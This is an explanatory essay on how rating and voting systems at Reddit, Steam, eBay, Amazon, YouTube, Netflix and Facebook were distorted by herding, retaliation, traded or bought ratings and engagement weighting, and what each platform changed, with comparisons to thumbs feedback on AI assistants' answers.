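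Growth may also disrupt a ranking even when nobody's taste changes. Motherboard's *Reddit admits its front page is broken* reported that the number of votes had become too large for the ranking formula as more casual visitors began to vote. Users had complained about which posts stayed on the front page, and some suspected that staff were picking them. Volume alone can't explain the problem, because if every post received ten times as many votes, each would gain the same 12.5 hours and the order would stay the same. The extra votes must have gone disproportionately to certain posts, most likely those already at the top, where casual visitors look.

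Growth can also reduce the role of luck. In 2013 a story often needed only two or three votes to reach the front page of Hacker News, so one reader's vote could decide whether it got there. By 2019 the threshold was much higher, according to an update by Luu. Luu had proposed putting randomly chosen new stories on the front page to give more of them a fair chance, but by 2019 so many poor submissions were arriving that a random slot would less often have gone to a good one.

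### Hiding and blurring the score

If visible scores sway voters, one remedy is to hide them. Since 2013, Reddit has let the moderators of each community hide the scores of new comments for up to a day. *How Collaborative Filtering Shapes Discussion on Reddit* (Tausczik and Cupani, 2020) examined 226 communities about programming and data science. Only 34 of them hid scores, typically for an hour. The study matched these with 34 similar communities that didn't, and compared five and a half months of discussion in the two groups.

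Posts were more likely to get a reply where scores were hidden (80%, compared with 71%). They also got more replies with links to other sources, and more bad replies, meaning ones that moderators deleted or voters scored at zero or below. But they got fewer replies containing code (0.14 blocks of code per post, compared with 0.24). Writing code takes effort, and people may be more willing to do it when others can see the score it earns. This is some evidence against the Fluff Principle, at least among programmers, who may recognize good code quickly.

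Tausczik and Cupani had also expected hidden scores to weaken the advantage of early comments and so produce longer debates among more people. They found little or no sign of this. But they measured the wording of replies and who replied to whom, not the votes, so they may have missed a reduction in herding. Each community also chose whether to hide scores. Those that did had about twice as many moderators before the matching, and any difference that remained afterward could account for some of the deleted replies.

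Hiding scores on Reddit also leaves the order of comments intact, so readers could still sort by score and see which comments ranked highest. This removes only part of the cue, whereas hiding scores would have removed all of it on the site that Muchnik and colleagues studied, where comments appeared by time.

Reddit blurred its vote counts for a different reason, which was to make it harder for spammers to tell whether their votes had counted. Suppose Reddit silently ignores the votes of a spammer's ten accounts. If the displayed count is exact, the spammer will notice that it hasn't moved and will open new accounts. Reddit therefore added false upvotes and downvotes to the displayed totals. This also misled honest users, because popular posts seemed to have many more opponents than they did. In 2014 Reddit replaced the two totals with the percentage of upvotes, as The Daily Dot's *Why Reddit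 users hate the site's new voting system* reported. In December 2016 it dropped more of the rules that masked scores and recalculated older posts, and many scores rose, according to The Verge's *Reddit upvote downvote scoring system recalculation* (2016). Reddit still blurred scores slightly after this change.

Blurring does nothing about herding, since a post with roughly 2,000 points looks just as popular as one with exactly 2,000.

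### A cautious estimate of approval

Sites also have to compare items with very different numbers of votes. A comment with 2 upvotes out of 2 has a perfect approval rate, but few people would bet on it against one with 90 out of 100. Miller (2009), in *How Not To Sort By Average Rating*, recommends ranking items by the Wilson lower bound, which Edwin B. Wilson worked out in 1927. Roughly speaking, it is the lowest approval rate that is still plausible given the votes so far:

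score = (p + z²/2n − z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the share of votes that are upvotes, n is the number of votes, and z sets the degree of caution. At the usual 95% confidence level, z is 1.96 and z² is about 3.84.

For a comment with 2 upvotes out of 2 votes, the numerator is 1 + 0.96 − 0.96 = 1 and the denominator is 1 + 1.92 = 2.92, so the score is about 0.34. For one with 90 out of 100, the numerator is 0.9 + 0.019 − 0.062 = 0.857 and the denominator is 1.038, so the score is about 0.83. The second comment ranks higher despite its lower approval rate because it has more votes.

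Reddit adopted this method for sorting comments in 2009 and named it "best". Stack Overflow's *Alternate Sorting Orders* (2009) quotes an explanation by Randall Munroe, who draws the web comic xkcd. A comment with 10 upvotes and 1 downvote can rank above one with 40 upvotes and 20 downvotes (the formula gives 0.62 and 0.54). Munroe argued that more votes would soon correct a mistaken ranking, because a comment near the top gets them quickly.

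That works for comments the formula overrates, but less well for those it underrates. A good comment that arrives late, with 2 votes out of 2, starts with a score of 0.34, below comments that have had hours to collect votes. Few people scroll down far enough to vote on it, so its score stays low. Single Lunch's *A decade later, Reddit's comment sorting still fails to do its job* (2019) argues that the "best" sort has failed at its main purpose of stopping the earliest comments from staying on top.

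The formula also depends on people using both buttons. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, hesitated to adopt it partly because its users lose some of their own reputation points when they downvote, so they seldom do. If nobody downvotes, the formula reduces to n ÷ (n + 3.84), which ranks items by number of votes. A heart reaction with no negative counterpart would have the same result.

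More fundamentally, the formula assumes that the votes are a fair sample of what readers think, and it corrects only for small sample size. If nineteen friends all upvote a comment, it scores 0.832, just above the 0.826 it would earn from 90 upvotes out of 100 votes by strangers. Honest voters can also distort the score if they are unrepresentative. In the earlier business plan example, the candid answer (30 thumbs up out of 40) has a Wilson score of 0.60 and the flattering one (50 out of 60) has 0.72, so the flattering answer still ranks higher.

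Miller suggests that some lists should divide upvotes by views instead of by total votes, since many people who find something mediocre don't bother to rate it. This counts every missing vote as a negative rating, just as scoring a heart as 1 and no heart as 0 does.

### Finding rings and cancelling votes

A few people may be enough to promote a post on Reddit. In 2016 the journalists Phil Harper and Jay McGregor got two made-up stories onto its front page for less than $200, according to SiliconANGLE's *Move over, Facebook* (2016). Glenski and Weninger think the most common form of manipulation is even smaller, with somebody asking a few friends to upvote a new post and then leaving it to grow. They consider mass voting campaigns fairly easy to detect, but a few friends who vote once leave much less of a pattern.

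Stack Overflow had a stronger reason to look for patterns, because votes there add to a user's permanent reputation, which brings extra powers on the site and can impress employers. In December 2008 it began running a daily script that cancelled abnormal votes. By the following March the script could also detect and delete sockpuppets, according to Stack Overflow's *More Voting Anomalies* (2009). The company kept its tests secret so nobody could work around them. It didn't ban or penalize the people responsible, because it expected them to give up if their gains vanished every day.

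Mazloomzadeh, Uddin and colleagues (2021), in *Reputation Gaming in Stack Overflow*, read 1,697 posts from forums where users discuss how the site is run. They found 74 that described reputation fraud and sorted the frauds into six types. Voting rings, in which members vote for one another's posts, came up most often. In other schemes, people downvoted somebody's old posts in revenge, made pointless edits to earn points, or offered a reward for the best answer and then gave it to a friend.

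The researchers then tried to detect rings from public data, which doesn't show who cast which vote. They started with 21,072 users who had each exchanged answers with at least one other user, and searched for groups that dealt almost entirely with one another. They considered a group suspicious if its members had answered one another many times and always quickly, had accepted every answer, or had posted nearly identical text. They also tested separately for users whose reputation had suddenly jumped.

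Stack Overflow had already taken reputation away from about 60 to 80% of the users these methods flagged. The rest might be cheats the site missed, or colleagues who really do answer each other's questions. In many suspicious groups, the site had penalized only one or two members. Since the researchers checked their results against Stack Overflow's own removals, they could not count rings that both their methods and the site had missed.

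Reddit now does this on a much larger scale. According to Engadget's *Reddit to combat AI with more AI*, it revokes nearly two million inauthentic votes a day and uses language models to look for suspicious behavior from the moment someone creates an account. That figure doesn't include the manipulation Reddit fails to catch.

Removing a false vote later, say after a day, also doesn't undo its influence, because the honest votes that followed it remain. Glenski and Weninger subtracted their own vote from every Reddit post before comparing scores, and the posts they had upvoted were still 11% ahead.

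## Steam, eBay and Amazon: traded, retaliatory and bought ratings

On Steam, eBay and Amazon, ratings affect what people buy, so every seller has a reason to influence them. Game developers on Steam gave away copies in exchange for votes, sellers on eBay retaliated against buyers who criticized them, and sellers on Amazon paid for positive reviews. Most of these ratings came from real customers, which made the problem harder to fix than the bots on Digg.

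### Voting games into the store

Steam is a large online store for PC games, run by the game company Valve. In Steam's early years, Valve's staff chose which games to sell, and they often disagreed. Valve's *Enlisting the community to help select new titles* (2012) announced that the company would ask players instead. Under the new system, called Greenlight, developers posted descriptions and videos of their games, and Valve used players' votes to decide which games to accept.

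Unknown developers struggled to get enough votes. One, writing for Game Developer, calculated that if 70% of visitors voted and 40% of those voted yes, a game might collect 300 to 500 yes votes. A game needed almost 2,000 to get into the top 100.

Developers could get votes more quickly by putting their games into cheap bundles sold on other sites and promising each buyer a Steam key, a code that unlocks a copy on Steam, if the game got through Greenlight. The developer Robert Fearon called these "Steam keys from the future" (Nutt, 2015, *Valve*). If a bundle sold 10,000 copies at a dollar each and one buyer in five voted for the game, the game would gain 2,000 votes.

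Valve wanted to know how many people would buy the game on Steam, but these voters wanted a copy they had already paid for or would get free. Valve could therefore learn little from their votes about whether anyone else would pay, even if every voter was a real person with one account. Some of them may also have liked the game.

In February 2015 Valve asked developers to stop giving away game keys for Greenlight votes, in a statement reproduced in Duncan's *Steam Ask Greenlight Projects to Not Give Keys for Votes*. Valve complained that each giveaway made other developers think they had to do the same to get noticed. It also warned that games with traded votes might wait much longer for approval, because it couldn't tell how many of their votes came from giveaways. This penalty was mild and did nothing about people who sold votes for cash. According to PC Invasion's *Steam Greenlight being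 undermined by cash for votes offers*, Steam users offered to sell votes to a new studio within hours of it putting its game *Tether* on Greenlight.

### Replacing the vote with a fee

Valve announced in February 2017 that it would close Greenlight, but it didn't give traded votes as a reason. In a statement reproduced in *Valve Will Replace Greenlight With Steam Direct* (Rainier, 2017), Valve said that more than 100 Greenlight games had each made at least $1 million, and that its staff would probably have rejected many of them under the system Greenlight replaced. Valve concluded that its customers had very different tastes and that it should let developers reach them directly. A single vote on whether a game belongs in the store works badly when some customers want only strategy games and others want only visual novels.

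A few months later Valve gave another reason. Steam players can earn virtual trading cards by playing a game, and then sell them. Some developers released fake games, generated thousands of keys for them and gave the keys to bots, which left the games running to collect cards. Destructoid's *Valve will be overhauling Steam Trading Cards to stop developers from gaming* quotes a post in which Valve explained that the developers made money even if no real person ever played. They first needed to get a game into the store, and ModDB's *Valve Is Shutting Down Steam Greenlight Today* (2017) reports that Valve thought the card scheme had motivated "quite a bit" of the submissions to Greenlight.

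Greenlight's replacement, Steam Direct, opened in June 2017 and charges developers $100 for each game. Greenlight had charged $100 only once, for as many games as a developer wanted to submit, according to Rock Paper Shotgun's *Valve confirm Steam Direct publishing fee*. A developer with 50 fake games would have paid $100 under Greenlight and $5,000 under Steam Direct. Valve returns the fee once a game has made more than $1,000 in the store, so honest developers whose games sell get it back. Valve also checks developers' identities and makes new ones wait 30 days before their first release.

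Valve had considered fees as high as $5,000. Some ModDB readers thought $100 was too low to keep out bad games. A teacher in Brazil who earned about $500 a month thought $100 was fair, but a much higher fee would have shut them out.

Valve also stopped a game from giving out cards until it was confident that real people were buying and playing it. The fee and the card rule arrived at about the same time, so it's hard to say which did more to discourage fake games. Valve expected to recognize fakes now, though it had failed to under Greenlight, because it would have far more data. Only a tiny part of Steam's players had used Greenlight, it told developers in a post quoted by GamesIndustry.biz. By the count in PC Gamer's *Steam Greenlight is closed, Steam Direct goes live next week*, nearly ten million players had cast just over 90 million votes in five years, or about nine each.

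### Free keys and Steam's review scores

Valve had a similar problem with reviews of games already in the store. A Steam review is positive or negative, and the main score is the percentage of positive reviews. A game's label changes from "Mixed" to "Positive" at 70%.

Developers can generate keys for free and give them to friends or use them on their own extra accounts. Suppose 60 of the 100 people who bought a game recommend it. If the developer hands out 40 keys and gets 40 positive reviews, the score rises from 60% to 71%. Valve (2016) found at least 160 games with a substantially higher share of positive reviews from key users than from people who had bought the game on Steam. Some of these gaps were innocent, because people who fund a game before it is made tend to love it. Others involved batches of duplicated reviews or accounts linked to the developer.

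Valve banned the reviews it could identify as fake and stopped counting key users' reviews toward the score. This changed the score label of about 14% of games, some up and some down. Most of them had been close to a cutoff. About 200 games lost their score altogether because they had only one or two reviews, none from a customer who bought the game on Steam.

The rule also excluded reviews by people who had backed a game on Kickstarter or bought it legitimately from another shop. PC Gamer's *Valve slightly tweaks Steam's review system again* reported that Valve went back to showing these reviews by default after developers complained. Valve still leaves them out of the score.

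Requiring a purchase makes fake reviews more expensive but not impossible. If a game costs $10 and the store keeps 30%, a developer who reimburses a friendly buyer loses $3, so the 40 extra reviews in the example would cost $120.

### Deciding which protests count

Players can also use reviews to protest. In a "review bomb", many people post negative reviews within a short time to lower a game's score. Players did this to *Metro Exodus* after its publisher moved the game to a rival store.

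Valve first responded in September 2017 by adding a chart of how a game's reviews had changed over time, so that shoppers could spot a sudden drop and read the reviews behind it. It had considered locking reviews during a protest, but expected the score to fall anyway once the lock ended, according to GameSpot's *Valve Is Addressing Steam's "Review-Bombing" Problem, Here's How*. Valve's Alden Kroll thought protesters were in one sense using reviews as intended, since they were telling others why not to buy the game, PC Gamer reported.

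In March 2019 Valve went further and began removing what it called off-topic review bombs from the score. Shacknews' *Valve to remove off-topic review bombs from Steam scores* reproduces the policy. Software flags unusual bursts of reviews on any game, and Valve's staff look into the cause. If they decide the complaint has little to do with whether future buyers will be happy with the game, Valve leaves every review from that period out of the score. The reviews stay on the page, and users can choose to see scores that include them.

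Valve admits that this discards honest reviews too, because its staff can't read every one. Losing them often has little effect on the score. Suppose 90% of a game's 10,000 reviews are positive. In one week it gets 2,000 protest reviews, all negative, and 300 ordinary ones, 270 of them positive. Counting everything, the score falls to 75%. Leaving out the whole week keeps it at 90%, the same as the positive share of the 300 ordinary reviews. The method goes wrong if the developer releases a broken update in the same week, because the score then doesn't reflect a real decline in quality.

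Deciding what counts as off-topic is harder. Valve debated whether complaints about software that restricts copying should count toward a game's score, and excluded them because it concluded that most players don't care enough about the issue. But *User Reviews*, its current guidance for developers, describes complaints about a game's business practices as valid feedback. Valve also has a financial interest in which reviews count, because it earns money from the games it sells. A company that trains an assistant would face the same conflict if users pressed thumbs down to protest a price rise. Those ratings would be poor evidence of the quality of the answers, but the company might be tempted to discard valid criticism along with them.

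### Why eBay's buyers kept quiet

Steam's players could criticize a game without fearing retaliation from its developer. On eBay, buyers and sellers rated each other as positive, neutral or negative, and each rating went public immediately. A buyer who complained could get a bad rating from the seller in return.

Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels (2012), in *Engineering Trust*, studied about 700,000 transactions from 2006 and 2007 in seven countries. About 70% of traders left a rating. If the two sides had decided independently, both would have rated each other in 49% of transactions (0.7 × 0.7), but they did so in 64%. Much of this was harmless, since people like to return a compliment, but the timing of the negative ratings suggests retaliation. When both sides left a bad rating, or one they later withdrew, the seller had rated second more than 85% of the time. Sellers who gave a negative rating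 typically did so within a day of receiving a negative one, but about three days after receiving a positive one.

Sellers could also use retaliation to get a bad rating removed. eBay let a buyer and seller withdraw their ratings if both agreed, so a seller could answer a negative rating with another and then offer to withdraw both. Future buyers could also see that a seller had retaliated before and expect the same if they complained.

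eBay first tried to give buyers a safer way to complain. From May 2007 they could add one to five stars for matters such as shipping speed, and sellers saw only their averages. But the older ratings were still more prominent, and sellers continued to retaliate. Hui, Saeedi and Sundaresan (2018), in *Adverse Selection or Moral Hazard, An Empirical Study*, examined electronics sales after the stars arrived. Sellers responded to a negative or neutral rating with one of their own 37% of the time, and to a positive rating only 0.04% of the time.

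Fear of retaliation made eBay's ratings much less informative. Klein, Lambertz and Stahl (2016), in *Market Transparency, Adverse Selection, and Moral Hazard*, collected records of about 15,000 eBay users. In June 2007 the average user had 99% positive ratings, and at least half of those with a score had 100%, so shoppers could hardly tell users apart by their scores.

### The 2008 rule and what it changed

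In January 2008 eBay announced that from May sellers could leave buyers only a positive rating or none. It said "buyers are more afraid than ever to leave honest, accurate feedback".

Complaints rose at first, as buyers who could now complain safely rated purchases they had made before the change. Then sellers adapted. Hui and colleagues found that negative ratings fell by half, low star ratings by 19%, and disputes, in which a buyer asks eBay to step in, by 17%. The fall in disputes suggests that buyers were having fewer bad experiences, not just rating them more kindly. However, the new rule applied to everyone at once, so the researchers couldn't compare the results with sellers still under the old rule, and other changes at eBay may have contributed.

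Klein and colleagues tracked the star ratings instead, since eBay hadn't changed those and sellers had never been able to see who gave them. The average rose by about 0.06 stars from 4.71. That is about three-tenths of a standard deviation, because sellers' averages were so close together. Sellers with below-median scores gained 0.09 stars and the others gained 0.03. Some of that difference may be luck, because sellers selected for low scores tend to do better the next time anyway.

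The two groups disagree about why buyers became happier. Klein and colleagues found no increase in the number of sellers who left eBay, so they concluded that the remaining sellers had improved. Hui and colleagues attribute 49 to 77% of the improvement to bad sellers leaving or selling less. They object that the other study followed established sellers, who seldom quit, and that bad sellers can sell less without leaving. When they applied their own method to that study's data, they still attributed 48 to 58% of the improvement to bad sellers leaving or selling less. Both effects probably contributed. Improvement by existing sellers is the more useful comparison for a company with a single assistant, which has no equivalent of bad sellers losing customers.

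eBay could have chosen a different remedy. Bolton and colleagues had also considered hiding each rating until both sides had rated or run out of time, so that neither could respond to the other. Airbnb later adopted this approach. It would have let eBay's sellers continue to warn one another about bad buyers, which the 2008 rule took away. But the researchers worried that removing every chance to return a favor would lead satisfied people to stop rating, so that the remaining ratings would be too negative.

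### Ratings that rise without better work

People can also hold back criticism when nobody threatens them. In 2015, John Horton and Joseph Golden studied oDesk, a site for hiring freelancers that is now called Upwork. According to a summary by Hui and colleagues, the pair found that ratings rose more than improvements in the freelancers' work could explain, and argued that leaving a bad rating had relatively large drawbacks for clients.

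A later version of the study, *Reputation Inflation*, written with Apostolos Filippas, focuses on clients' reluctance to harm the person they are rating, which pushes ratings up over time. Suppose a freelancer has four 5-star ratings, and the average on the site is 4.8. A client thinks the work was merely acceptable and wants to give 3 stars. That would lower the freelancer's average to 4.6, which looks poor by comparison and might lose them their next job. The client gives 5 stars instead, which slightly raises the site's average and makes the next honest 3-star rating more damaging.

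This is a form of voter drift, because the same rating comes to mean something different. A reward model trained on several years of such ratings would treat an old 4 and a new 4 as equal, although the old 4 was stronger praise. eBay described what each star rating meant (four stars for shipping speed meant the item had shipped "quickly"), and Klein and colleagues thought this made a gradual shift in meaning less likely.

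Missing reviews also bias ratings. Studies of eBay and Airbnb that Hui and colleagues cite found that people who left no review had worse experiences, on average, than those who did. A company that treats silence as neutral would therefore overestimate how satisfied its users are.

### Buying praise on Amazon

Amazon's customers had no reason to fear retaliation from sellers, but some accepted money from them for reviews. *The Market for Fake Reviews* (2022), by Sherry He, Brett Hollenbeck and Davide Proserpio, studied private groups on Facebook and other sites where sellers looked for reviewers. A seller would show a product and ask people to buy it on Amazon and post a glowing review, usually in return for a full refund.

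A review costs the seller less than the amount refunded. If a $20 gadget costs $6 to make and deliver, and Amazon charges a $3 fee, the seller receives $17 from Amazon and refunds the reviewer $20. The review costs the seller that $3 difference plus the $6 gadget, or $9. The sale may also improve the product's sales rank.

UCLA students working with the researchers joined the groups and recorded which products sellers were promoting and when each promotion started and stopped. The researchers then matched these dates to each product's ratings, sales rank, prices and advertising on Amazon, as they explain in an article republished by the American Association for Physician Leadership. Studies of fake reviews often rely on guessing from the wording which ones are fake, but these researchers had seen the sellers asking for them.

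The groups covered many kinds of products, including some that already had high ratings and plenty of reviews. Buying reviews raised a product's average rating and number of reviews, but only for a short time. Sellers who buy reviews may also cut prices or advertise more, so the team used a sharp but temporary change in Amazon's policy to separate the effect of ratings from these other causes. They found that manipulating ratings had a large effect on sales.

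The article also estimates that as many as 4.5 million sellers had used such groups in the past year. This estimate is uncertain because it extrapolates from the groups the students could observe. The article has much firmer data for the effects on ratings and sales.

### Verification, deletion and the law

Amazon labels a review "Verified Purchase" if the reviewer bought the product there. The refund scheme gets around this completely, because each dishonest review comes from a different customer who really did buy the product with an ordinary account. Verification only works against people who review products without buying them, such as one person writing a hundred reviews.

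Amazon also deletes reviews it considers fake. But a seller whose sales rise for a few weeks before the deletion keeps the money from those sales, along with any honest reviews from the extra customers, so even a brief rise in ratings can be worth paying for. Similarly, deleting a false thumbs up from a database doesn't change a model that has already learned from it, so the company would have to go back to an earlier version or train again.

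Lawsuits target the organizers instead. In 2022 Amazon sued the administrators of more than 10,000 Facebook groups that it accused of arranging fake reviews. New groups are easy to start, but organizers who are sued risk losing more than a free account.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, adopted a rule against fake reviews in August 2024, and it took effect that October. The rule bans writing, selling or buying fake reviews, including ones written by AI, and paying for reviews on condition that they are positive or negative. Courts can fine businesses that knowingly break it, initially up to $51,744 per violation. In December 2025 the FTC sent warning letters to ten companies about possible violations. The warnings are a modest start and may have little influence on sellers in other countries.

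The rule would probably not cover fake thumbs ratings on an assistant's answers. It defines a consumer review as an evaluation of a product, service or business published on a site or platform that displays such evaluations, and other users never see thumbs ratings.

### Whether assistants offer the same opportunities

People traded votes on Greenlight and bought reviews on Amazon because a good result made money for someone outside the company running the site. Few outsiders gain anything from a thumbs up on a single ChatGPT answer, but that would change if thumbs affected which products an assistant recommended. A headphone maker could then pay real users, each with one account, to ask for advice and approve the answers that named its brand.

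Buyers on eBay stayed silent because the seller could retaliate with a bad rating. An assistant can't rate its user, so its users don't have this most obvious reason for silence. They might still be reluctant to criticize a customer-service chat if they thought the rating would count against a human employee.

Cheap accounts and free keys let one person supply many ratings. An AI company could count thumbs only from paying subscribers, just as Steam counts only reviews from people who bought the game there. Someone faking ratings would then have to buy a subscription for each fake rater, but the company would lose ratings from free users, who may want quite different things from an assistant.

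## YouTube, Netflix and Facebook: replacing one approval signal with another

Most people who rated a video on YouTube or pressed an emoji on Facebook had nothing to gain, but their ratings could still mislead the companies. YouTube, Netflix and Facebook each replaced or reweighted signals they no longer trusted. On YouTube and Facebook, the people who made videos and posts then adapted to the new signals.

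### From stars to thumbs

In 2009 YouTube viewers rated videos from one to five stars. That September the company published a chart showing that the overwhelming majority of videos had five-star ratings. The AppsLab's *What's the Best Way to Collect Ratings?* (2009) compared the number of two-, three- and four-star ratings to a rounding error. YouTube's *Five Stars Dominate Ratings* offers an explanation: "Great videos prompt action; anything less prompts indifference." If people who found a video mediocre seldom rated it, its average rating was a poor measure of what most viewers thought.

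On March 31, 2010, YouTube replaced the stars with like and dislike buttons as part of a simpler video page, described in its announcement *New video page launches for all users* (2010). Shiva Rajaraman, a product manager, told journalists that more than 90% of videos had five stars and most of the rest had one, eWeek reported. With ratings this extreme, switching to two buttons loses very little information, but it doesn't reveal the opinions of viewers who didn't rate. The announcement included no figures on how the new buttons affected rating.

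Netflix complained instead that some members gave documentaries five stars and silly movies three, but watched the silly movies more often. *Netflix Is Replacing Star Ratings With Thumbs Up or Thumbs Down* (Samuelson, 2017) reports that the company tested thumbs with hundreds of thousands of users in 2016 and got 200% more ratings. Netflix switched to thumbs in 2017 and began showing members a percentage for how well each title matched their tastes.

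Tripling the number of ratings cuts the random error in a film's score by about 40%. It doesn't correct for bias in who chooses to rate, and it isn't evidence that Netflix's recommendations improved.

Thumbs also record less detail than star ratings. Suppose 80 people give one film five stars and 20 give it one, while another film gets four stars from 80 people and two from 20. The films average 4.2 and 3.6 stars, but both would probably get 80% thumbs up. In 2022 Netflix added a "two thumbs up" button for titles people loved, which restored part of the distinction.

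### From clicks to minutes

YouTube also learned from viewers' behavior, without asking them for ratings. Until 2012 its suggestions favored videos that attracted clicks. In *On YouTube's recommendation system* (2021), Cristos Goodrow, a vice president of engineering, gives the example of a viewer who wants highlights of a Wimbledon match. The viewer clicks on a video that promises footage and finds somebody in a bedroom talking about the match. The next suggestion is another fan talking. The system counts each click as a success, even though neither video shows the highlights the viewer wanted.

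In March 2012, YouTube changed its suggested videos to favor watch time. It later did the same for search, according to Adweek's *YouTube Puts More Focus On Time Watched Over Views*. YouTube said years later that views immediately fell by 20%.

YouTube and Softpedia gave conflicting accounts of the effect on total viewing time. In August 2012 YouTube said the time people spent watching across the site had risen immediately and kept rising. Softpedia reported that total time had fallen, although the average time per video had risen from 3.39 minutes in January to 3.95. A 20% fall in views combined with that 17% rise would reduce total viewing time by about 7%, which fits Softpedia's account better. But these figures may cover different periods, so the calculation isn't conclusive.

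Creators soon began guessing what the new system rewarded. Some made shorter videos so that viewers would finish a larger share of them, and others made longer ones to collect more minutes. A 4-minute video that people watch 90% of has a higher completion rate than a 12-minute video they abandon halfway, but it yields only 3.6 minutes per view instead of 6. YouTube told creators that neither tactic would reliably work, because it looked at how much a video added to a person's whole session, including whatever they watched next.

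Watch time had its own bias, toward sensational videos. In 2015 YouTube noticed tabloid-style videos on people's homepages and began to demote them. By 2019 critics inside and outside the company were saying that watch time rewarded outlandish and offensive videos, according to Fortune (2019). Yet when YouTube demoted salacious and tabloid-style videos, total watch time rose by 0.5% over two and a half months. The system had apparently been promoting videos that kept people watching in the short term but made them watch slightly less in the long run.

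### Asking viewers what was worth their time

Goodrow admits to staying up late watching random videos instead of learning a language or a recipe. To separate regretted viewing from the rest, YouTube began using surveys that ask people to rate videos they have watched from one to five stars. The company counts the time as "valued watchtime" only if they give four or five. Ten minutes spent on a video rated five stars therefore adds more to the total than half an hour on one rated two.

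Most viewings don't produce a survey response, so YouTube trained a model to predict what each viewer would have answered. The model serves much the same purpose as an assistant's reward model. YouTube tests it by withholding some survey responses from training and comparing them with the model's predictions. This shows whether the model can predict the answers of people who respond to surveys, but not whether it can predict what people who ignore them would have said.

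The surveys use the same five-star scale that YouTube abandoned in 2010. But YouTube now asks viewers for a rating and then asks for a reason, so it should hear from more people who felt lukewarm about a video.

Satisfaction can still be a bad guide, since, as YouTube concedes, a person may be very satisfied by a video claiming that the Earth is flat. For news and information, the company therefore has human evaluators rate a sample of videos for accuracy, expertise and potential harm, using published guidelines. It then trains models on these ratings to judge the rest. In 2019 it began to demote "borderline" videos, which come close to breaking its rules. In the United States, the time viewers spent watching recommended borderline videos from channels they didn't subscribe to fell by 70%. This figure comes from YouTube and depends on which videos the company's classifier labels as borderline.

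### Hiding the dislikes

YouTube kept the thumbs alongside these newer signals, and some people used them to harass creators through "dislike attacks", in which a group tries to drive up the number of dislikes on a video. On November 10, 2021, YouTube hid dislike counts from viewers, as Tubefilter's *YouTube Is Privating ‘Dislike’ Counts On All Videos* (2021) reported. Creators can still see their own counts, and a dislike still affects what YouTube recommends to the person who gave it.

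The decision followed an experiment earlier that year in which viewers could press the dislike button but couldn't see the count. YouTube found that these viewers were less likely to join attacks, but didn't say by how much. It also found that attacks disproportionately targeted small channels. Google's *YouTube makes dislikes private, Facebook Subscriptions, more* adds that hiding the counts didn't hurt viewership.

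YouTube acknowledged that some viewers had used the dislike count to decide whether to watch a video and would no longer be able to. Someone trying to fix a boiler, for example, could no longer see that most people disliked a repair video. Stable viewership doesn't show that this loss was harmless, because people who can't spot a bad video in advance may watch it.

The site still collects the votes, but other users can't react to them, as with Reddit's hidden comment scores. Thumbs feedback to an AI company is also private, so a group that agreed to mislead the company with it wouldn't have the satisfaction of watching a number rise.

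### Five points for a reaction

Facebook added five emoji reactions to its like button in February 2016: love, haha, wow, sad and angry. A year later it began giving them more weight than likes in ranking posts. It had concluded that the extra step of picking an emoji was "an even stronger signal" that a person wanted to see that type of post, according to HuffPost's *Facebook Prioritizes What Makes You 'Sad' Or 'Angry' Over What You 'Like'*. In public the company described the difference as small. *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021) reported that each reaction counted as much as five likes, based on internal documents later disclosed by Frances Haugen, a former product manager.

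In January 2018 Facebook rebuilt its News Feed around a broader score called "meaningful social interactions". The company said it wanted people to connect with one another instead of consuming media alone. Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, found from internal documents that it was also responding to a decline in comments, likes and reshares through 2017, which it feared would eventually lead people to leave.

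Metz, in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, gives the points Facebook used in the first half of 2018:

| Response to a post | Points |
| --- | --- |
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, or reshare without added text | 5 |
| RSVP to an event | 15 |
| Substantial comment, message or reshare | 30 |

Facebook then adjusted the points for how close the two people were. It multiplied the points by 0.5 if the people's only connection was belonging to the same group, and by 0.3 if they were strangers. To rank a post, it estimated how likely a user was to respond in each way.

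The company had settled on these weights in little more than a month. It surveyed over 69,000 people in five countries about what feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. It also used experiments in which some posts got extra likes or comments, to predict how many more posts their authors would write. The weights therefore partly reflected what kept people posting rather than what was good to read.

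In a made-up example, a thousand people see a post about somebody's new coffee machine and give it 100 likes and 5 substantial comments. Another thousand see a political insult and give it 30 likes, 20 angry reactions and 20 substantial comments. The coffee machine post gets more responses, 105 to 70, but it scores 250 points and the insult scores 730. If everyone arguing about the insult were a stranger to its author, the 0.3 multiplier would reduce its score to 219. The discount would not apply to friends who reshared the insult and argued about it among themselves.

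The new score did much of what Facebook wanted. Tests in August 2018 found that it had slowed the fall in comments and mostly increased the number of people using Facebook each day. But in surveys that summer, many users said their feeds had become worse.

### What an angry face meant

An employee had foreseen part of the problem in late 2017. According to a report carried by Canal Meio, the employee asked colleagues whether the extra weight would favor controversy. The employee's example was that a post about buying a coffee might get a few likes, while "Steve Bannon Punches Hillary" would get angry faces and perhaps five times the distribution. Colleagues replied that this was possible.

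In 2019 Facebook's data scientists found that angry reactions were much more common on posts containing misinformation, toxic political content and low-quality news. Some people presumably pressed the angry face to object to a post, as Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, had publicly suggested, but Facebook's ranking formula counted the reaction in the post's favor. Complaints in the comments also raised a post's ranking, according to internal research described in CBS News' *Liberals to "Moscow Mitch," conservatives to QAnon*.

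Other emojis were ambiguous too. The more haha reactions a political post received, the less likely its viewers were to consider it trustworthy or important. In Myanmar, people took a haha on a serious post as an insult.

Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* objects that press coverage singled out anger even though Facebook gave all five emojis the same weight. The objection is fair. A 2020 document counted 429 million angry reactions a week, against 11 billion loves and 63 billion likes. At five points per emoji, anger would have supplied less than 2% of the points from those three buttons. But the angry reactions were concentrated on the worst posts, where they could matter much more than their overall share suggests.

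### How publishers and parties adapted

In the fall of 2018, Jonah Peretti, BuzzFeed's chief executive, emailed a Facebook official to complain that the most divisive material was spreading furthest. A BuzzFeed list of things that white people are supposedly guilty of saying had received 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people attacking the list or arguing about race. BuzzFeed's posts about animals and self-care did poorly. Peretti wrote that the staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform".

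Peretti had an interest in blaming the change, since BuzzFeed's traffic had dropped 13% in the first half of 2018. But that November, Facebook found in its own analysis that links to BuzzFeed got more clicks when their comments were more negative, as did links to 13 other popular publishers and sites. This correlation doesn't prove that the comments caused the clicks, but it gave publishers a reason to provoke negative comments.

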